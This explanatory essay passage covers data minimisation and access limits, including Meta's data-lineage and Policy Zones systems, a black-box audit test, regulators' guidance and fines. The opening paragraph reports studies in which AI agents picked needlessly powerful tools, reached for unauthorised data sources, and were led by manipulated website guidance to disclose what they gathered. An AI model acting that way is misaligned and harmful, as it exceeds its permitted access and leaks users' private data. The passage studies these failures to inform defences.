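Giving an agent broad access and telling it to use only what it needs is convenient but unreliable. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. *GapLeak* found that agents that lack information tend to turn to sources they are not authorised to use, and that manipulated guidance on a website can then induce them to disclose what they have gathered. Instructing the agents to follow least privilege only partly reduced these leaks, because they could still reach the data, and it also caused them to complete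 fewer tasks.

Technical limits can make tasks fail as well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how many attacks a system prevents, how often it refuses something the task needed, and how much work it creates for users. If the nurse's agent can search only her doctor's messages and the referral came from a hospital, she has to approve a wider search or find the number herself. Finding it might take her two minutes, and the agent would not need to open the rest of her mail.

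## Enforcing the limits inside and outside companies

The nurse can approve each request her agent makes, but nobody can approve every request at a company where thousands of employees and programs read millions of tables. Companies therefore use software to make most access decisions.

The usual method is *role-based access control*, in which an administrator gives permissions to job roles instead of individual people. At the hospital, billing clerks might have access to invoices and analysts to the training table. A clerk who moves to reception loses access to the invoices and gains access to the appointment book, without anyone having to review that clerk's permissions one by one.

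A role doesn't restrict what its holder does with the data, however. An analyst who can open the training table to build the disease model can also use it to predict which patients will pay late. *Purpose-based access control* attaches a list of permitted purposes to each table, and every program that opens the table has to declare one. The declaration could be false, so the method works best if somebody reviews the program and sets its purpose beforehand.

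Both methods check permissions only at the moment of access. If the analyst saves a copy, the new table takes on the permissions of the analyst's folder. In a post on purpose limitation, Meta (2024) adds that access lists force a company to keep data for different purposes in physically separate tables, and to audit them frequently as its programs change. Meta says these checks "did not scale" once it had to enforce restrictions across dozens of systems.

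### How data lose their origins

To enforce a restriction on copies, a company needs *data lineage*, a record of where each item came from and where it went. Ordinary data work tends to destroy this information. A patient's clinic visits might go through these stages:

| Stage | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | Patient, clinic and date of each visit | Nothing |
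| Copy in an analyst's folder | The same columns | The original's restrictions, and any later corrections or deletions |
| Join with insurance payments | Visits and payments in one table | Which columns came from which source |
| Feature | A column called "v12" with the value 7 | The clinics, the dates, and any sign that this is health data |
| Model | Parameters | The individual patients |

If the hospital later has to stop using clinic visits for predictions, searching its tables for clinic names won't find the column "v12".

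Meta (2025) describes how it reconstructs such links, using the religion that people enter in Facebook Dating as an example. The dating service may use this information to suggest matches, but other Facebook products are not allowed to use it to personalise what people see. Software samples the values that reach a web server and compares them with what the server logs. The link is clear if "Atheist" comes in and is logged unchanged, or if "Buddhist" comes in and is logged inside a longer piece of text. But if a list of two religions comes in and the server logs only the number 2, the values don't match, and a person may have to decide whether they are connected.

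Meta also traces data by analysing the code and settings of its programs. A database query specifies the tables it reads and writes, and a training job's settings specify its inputs, so software can link data about religion to the dating model even after another program has turned that data into a score. This analysis produces false alarms because some of the code never runs. It also requires a catalogue of every table, model and web address that handles data, which took Meta several years to compile.

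### The 2021 memo and what came after

Facebook's privacy engineers described what happens without such a record in a 2021 memo, which the news site Motherboard obtained the following year. "We've built systems with open borders," they wrote, comparing user data to ink poured into a lake that they could not see how to put back in the bottle. The company therefore couldn't confidently make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected it to.

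Facebook had already used phone numbers for friend suggestions and advertising when people had supplied them to secure their accounts. A spokesperson denied that the memo showed any breach of the law and said it left out the company's extensive controls. But company representatives told Motherboard that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data.

Two Facebook engineers gave similar evidence in a lawsuit in March 2022. According to The Intercept (2022), a court-appointed expert asked them what personal data 55 of the company's subsystems held. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, replied that no single person could answer and that even a team would need significant effort. He said engineers there rarely drew diagrams of where data went because the code often served as its own documentation. Meta responded that it was unsurprising that one engineer didn't know where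 all the data were. That is reasonable, but the expert had also asked for documentation, and the company had little to give him.

Meta has since put much of its effort into *Policy Zones*, which attach restrictions to the data themselves. In a post on its data warehouse, Meta (2025) explains the main rule: anything a program computes from restricted data must carry restrictions at least as strict. For data about messages, such as delivery times, it works like this:

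1. An engineer labels the source "MESSAGING_DATA". A central file lists the purposes for which programs may use data with that label.
2. When someone submits a query, software works out which tables it reads and where it will write the result.
3. The software checks whether the query's purpose is on the list and whether the output table has the same label.
4. If either check fails, the system blocks the query. The engineer can then label the output table, drop the restricted data, or declare that the output no longer contains any.

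The last option, *reclassification*, prevents "label creep". Without it, a program that read one restricted table would spread the label to everything it produced, until the label no longer distinguished restricted data from other data. But reclassification depends on somebody's judgement, and an engineer who wrongly decides that a column is harmless removes the protection from everything computed from it afterwards.

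A machine learning training job inherits the same labels from the tables it reads and passes them to the finished model. Meta's *Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (2025) describes how a job that uses conversations with the company's AI glasses starts only if its purpose is permitted for every dataset involved.

By October 2026, the software that runs these checks was built into the programs that connect to hundreds of Meta's data systems, and it performed billions of checks per second. *PrivacyLib* (2026) reports that engineers previously took months to implement a new requirement because they had to build it into each system separately. Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, who wrote the paper, have also added a module for the company's internal AI agents, whose routes to data nobody can list in advance. The module links each access to the agent's session, but only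 for tools that support this. For the glasses, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta is also introducing a secure cloud system meant to keep the company itself from reading users' data.

By Meta's account, these systems address much of the memo's complaint. In 2024, some of Meta's systems still relied on the older checks, and a complex requirement could occupy hundreds or thousands of engineers. Policy Zones also enforce only purpose limitation, and only for the purposes that Meta has written into the central file. Meta can use them to show that data about religion reaches only the dating model, but not that the model needs it.

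### Taking an attribute away

A company can find out whether its model needs an attribute by retraining the model without it. An outsider usually can't, because companies guard their models and training data. In *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella devised a test that requires only submitting inputs to a model and seeing its predictions.

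The auditor picks an attribute, gives it the same value for everyone, and counts how many predictions change. Their name for the share that changes is *instability*. If it is close to zero, the model would do much the same without knowing the true values. These made-up results are for a version of the hospital's model that uses three attributes:

| Attribute | Value given to everyone | Predictions changed, out of 1,000 |
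|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 40 | 240 |
| Age | 40 to 64 | 130 |
| Age | 65 or over | 190 |
| Smoker | Yes | 310 |
| Smoker | No | 90 |
| Shoe size | Small | 2 |
| Shoe size | Large | 4 |

The model's data minimisation *level* is the lowest share in the table, which is 0.2%. If the auditor requires 1%, the model fails because of shoe size. Without shoe size, its level would rise to 9%, so replacing any one of the remaining attributes with a constant would change the predictions for at least 9% of patients, whatever the constant.

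An auditor who has tested only a sample of patients can't be certain of these shares. Rastegarpanah and colleagues therefore calculate how likely each one is to be below the required level. They describe the uncertainty with a *beta distribution*, a standard curve for an unknown share. It starts as Beta(½, ½), and after S tests that changed the prediction and F tests that didn't, it becomes

Beta(½ + S, ½ + F)

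The auditor uses this curve to find the probability that the true share is below 1%, and does the same for every combination of attribute and value. At 95% confidence, the model passes if these probabilities add up to no more than 5%. It fails as soon as any one of them reaches 95%. Otherwise, the auditor keeps testing. If giving everyone small shoes never changed a prediction, about 190 tests would be enough to fail the model.

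Passing a model takes more work because the auditor has to rule out every combination. Trying each value on every available record took 14.2 million queries for a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns over $50,000, and 518,000 for a model that ranks nursery school applications. Rastegarpanah and colleagues developed methods that could guarantee the same level with less than 5% of the queries by choosing each test based on the earlier results. Their "greedy" method, for example, always tests the combination that currently seems most likely to fall short.

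They also built a system that asked for one more attribute than its model used. Every version of the audit caught the extra request in all 20 runs, and the targeted methods needed about a tenth as many queries as testing all combinations equally.

### What queries can't reveal

The test doesn't require the auditor to know what the model is for. Rastegarpanah and colleagues consider this an advantage, since companies often justify collecting data with vague phrases such as "for improving service". But without knowing the purpose, the auditor can't tell whether an attribute makes the predictions better or merely different. A lender's model that used "Monsieur" and "Madame" to change one decision in twenty would easily pass at the 1% level.

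An audit that counts changed predictions can also make a necessary attribute look unnecessary. If one patient in 500 has an allergy, recording everyone as free of it changes at most 0.2% of predictions, even if the model needs that information to keep those patients safe. Attributes that largely duplicate each other cause a different error. If a model flags patients who have either a high weight or a large waist, and nearly all of them have both, replacing either attribute alone changes almost nothing. Both then look unnecessary, although the model needs one of them. Rastegarpanah and colleagues tested only single attributes and left combinations to future work.

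The test also doesn't show whether coarser data would be enough. Age passes in the example, but the auditor doesn't learn whether the hospital needs dates of birth or just three age ranges. A company could also game the test by making its model respond slightly to shoe size, enough to change 1% of borderline predictions.

The result also depends on whose records the auditor uses. An attribute such as "retired" would hardly ever matter in a sample of students. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that outside audits can give biased results when the auditor doesn't know the make-up of the platform's users, and proposes that the platform and the auditor work together.

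The largest gap is in checking what happened before the model went into use. The hospital might have trained it on a million patients when 10,000 would have been enough. It might have collected 40 attributes but used only three, and it might still have all 40 in a forgotten folder. However many queries the auditor sent, the model's answers would not reveal the unused attributes or the folder. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) still calls it unclear how an audit could verify data minimisation. It proposes editing a trained model to use fewer inputs, which requires access to the model's internal structure.

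### What regulators ask to see

Because outsiders can see so little, regulators ask companies to keep records. In its audit guidance for AI, the ICO expects a review at each stage of development, before the system goes live. The developer should justify keeping personal data and confirm that it has deleted any that turned out to be irrelevant. It should record the justification in the data protection impact assessment, which the law requires for high-risk processing.

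The ICO's checks include whether a postcode would give the same result as a full address and whether less data would be enough. The ICO also asks developers to index the personal data used in each phase, trace it automatically through the system, log who accesses or changes it, and find duplicates left over from research. These measures amount to a smaller version of the system Meta spent years building.

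A retention schedule should set out when the developer will delete each category of data, and any exception needs a written reason. The ICO acknowledges that a developer who deletes the training data may be unable to reproduce the model's results later. Auditors may be unable to reproduce them either. If a hospital promptly deletes its records, as the law requires, nobody can then check whether a smaller set would have worked.

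The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) covers AI systems from design to retirement and pairs each risk with technical measures. For data minimisation, the risk it identifies is the indiscriminate collection and storage of personal data. Institutions have to judge for themselves how likely and serious each risk is, and show how they dealt with it. If they can't reduce a risk by reasonable means, they may have to find a different solution or consult the EDPS before going ahead.

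Good records help an honest developer notice waste and give an inspector a starting point. They are much weaker evidence against a developer who wants to keep everything, because that developer both decides what to collect and writes the justification.

### Fines, and an order to delete models

Regulators have acted on excessive collection, usually in cases where no experiment was needed to recognise it.

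In October 2020 the Hamburg data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million over its service centre in Nuremberg. Managers there had talked to employees returning from holiday or sick leave and recorded details such as diagnoses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of these notes. The practice became known when a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for several hours. H&M apologised and agreed to compensate the employees. Tighter permissions would have reduced the number of readers, but the company had no good reason to record most of this information.

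In March 2023 the CNIL fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000, in part for recording customers' locations every 30 seconds. The company said it needed the data to deal with theft, accidents, traffic fines and complaints. The CNIL considered each purpose and found that none justified tracking all customers almost continuously.

California's privacy agency settled with the carmaker Honda for $632,500 in March 2025. Among other violations, Honda had required people who wanted to stop it from selling or sharing their data to fill in a form with their name, address, email address and phone number. Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find someone in its database. It agreed to change the process.

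In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models and algorithms as well as data. Everalbum, the developer of the photo app Ever, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, it paid no fine but had to delete those people's pictures and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

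The FTC used the same remedy in 2023 against Ring, Amazon's home security camera company. It alleged that Ring had let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's videos, and had used the videos to train algorithms without consent. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Under the settlement, Ring paid $5.8 million towards refunds and had to delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

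Deleting the data alone would have left those models unchanged. For example, if a hospital averages three patients' blood pressure readings of 130, 140 and 180, it gets 150. Deleting the third patient's record does not change the stored average. To get 135, the hospital has to recalculate the average or subtract that patient's contribution. In a neural network, each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a record used early on affects every later step and leaves no separate contribution to subtract. A company that deletes only the data therefore keeps the benefit of it, and, as Staab and colleagues note, an attacker may still be able to recover some of the data from the model's parameters.

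Deleting the model removes both, and the company loses something worth more to it than a small fine. But the company has to know which models it trained on the data, including later versions and models that learned from the first one's outputs. The engineers who wrote the 2021 memo would have struggled to list them all. Deletion can also be disproportionate, since it makes little sense to destroy a model that helps thousands of other patients if only one patient's record was unlawful.

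### Why enforcement is weak

Many privacy fines follow a leak. In May 2026 the Italian authority fined the phone company Wind Tre €1.7 million over breaches that exposed more than 365,000 customers. *Italy fines Wind Tre €1.7m over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that attackers used fake technical support calls and 2 million automated requests, and obtained the payment data of 41,359 people. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures* lists the security of processing among the legal grounds. Unnecessary data that stay in a database are harder to detect than a leak, which has a date, victims and usually a trail in the company's logs. H&M might still be keeping its notes if nobody had made a mistake with the settings.

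When a regulator does investigate, it has to judge necessity against a purpose and an accuracy target that the company chose. The company is also usually the only party able to test whether less data would be enough, and it has little reason to try. If a hospital discovers that 10,000 records work as well as a million, it has to delete 990,000 records that might be useful one day, and it has created evidence that it collected too much. If it never runs the experiment, it can say in good faith that it knows of no smaller dataset that works. The duty to show compliance is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if a regulator reads the documents closely enough to notice that the experiment is missing.

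The harm from keeping unneeded data is spread across many people in small amounts. Suppose a company earns €500,000 by keeping an attribute it doesn't need about a million customers, and the added risk of theft or misuse costs each of them €2 on average. The total harm is €2 million, four times the gain, but each customer's loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. If the chance of a fine is 1 in 100, the fine has to exceed €50 million to make keeping the data unprofitable on average. That is more than H&M paid, and hundreds of times what Cityscoot paid. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue for such breaches, so regulators could fine only a very large company that much.

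Part of the problem is that some developers misunderstand data minimisation. Staab and colleagues blame abstract legal definitions and a lack of technical guidance, which lead many developers to interpret the rule narrowly, so they remove names and obviously sensitive fields but overlook everything else. Clearer instructions would do more than larger fines to correct this.

### Bans, published targets and access for auditors

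A legislator can avoid the question of whether data is necessary by banning particular uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. Such a ban applies however the company words its purpose, and an inspector can enforce it without plotting a learning curve. Song and Shmatikov also favoured rules on use, because models learn attributes that nobody intended them to learn.

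Legislators can only ban uses of data they have thought of, and a ban has to do more good than harm in every case it covers. Bans also don't prevent the use of unnecessary data for permitted purposes. For example, predicting disease is a good purpose, so a hospital could use a million unnecessary records for it without breaking a ban. Bans therefore suit uses that would be objectionable with any amount of data.

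For permitted uses, companies could publish their target accuracy, such as the weather company's 85%, before they collect any data. Regulators could set common targets for similar products so that a company couldn't choose a target that only its own dataset can reach.

However, a target for average accuracy would leave a conflict between groups. In *Tools for responsible decision-making in machine learning*, Rastegarpanah (2021) shows that a classifier that is as accurate as possible can't, in general, have all three of these properties: it uses no more data than it needs, it uses the same attributes for everyone, and it is equally accurate for different groups. For example, a lender might be able to judge employees by their salary alone but need bank statements to judge self-employed people equally well. If it asks everyone for statements, it collects too much from employees. If it asks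 only the self-employed, they give up more privacy. If it asks nobody, it makes more mistakes about the self-employed. A published target should therefore state the accuracy for each group and whether the company may ask some people for more data than others.

Somebody outside the company would also have to check whether it met the target with the data it said it needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a model. They could then run Rastegarpanah and colleagues' test and identify forms that ask for attributes the model ignores. To examine training and storage, auditors would need much more, including the lineage records, deletion logs and results of training on smaller samples.

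Companies may object that giving auditors access exposes trade secrets and hands personal data to another recipient, but there are ways to limit how much personal data the auditor receives. *Access Denied* (2025) found that auditors checking whether a model treats groups equally could get the same results with fewer records and without most of the attributes. Synthetic data were no substitute, because even advanced methods of generating them hid the differences between groups. The company could also run the experiments on its own computers while the auditor chose the samples and saw only the scores.

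Access for auditors seems the most useful of these remedies, because without it outsiders cannot check a company's published target. It would work best for models like the hospital's, which an auditor could retrain on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records in an afternoon. Retraining a large language model even once is so expensive that an auditor would have to experiment on smaller models and estimate the results for the large one, and the company could reasonably dispute that estimate.
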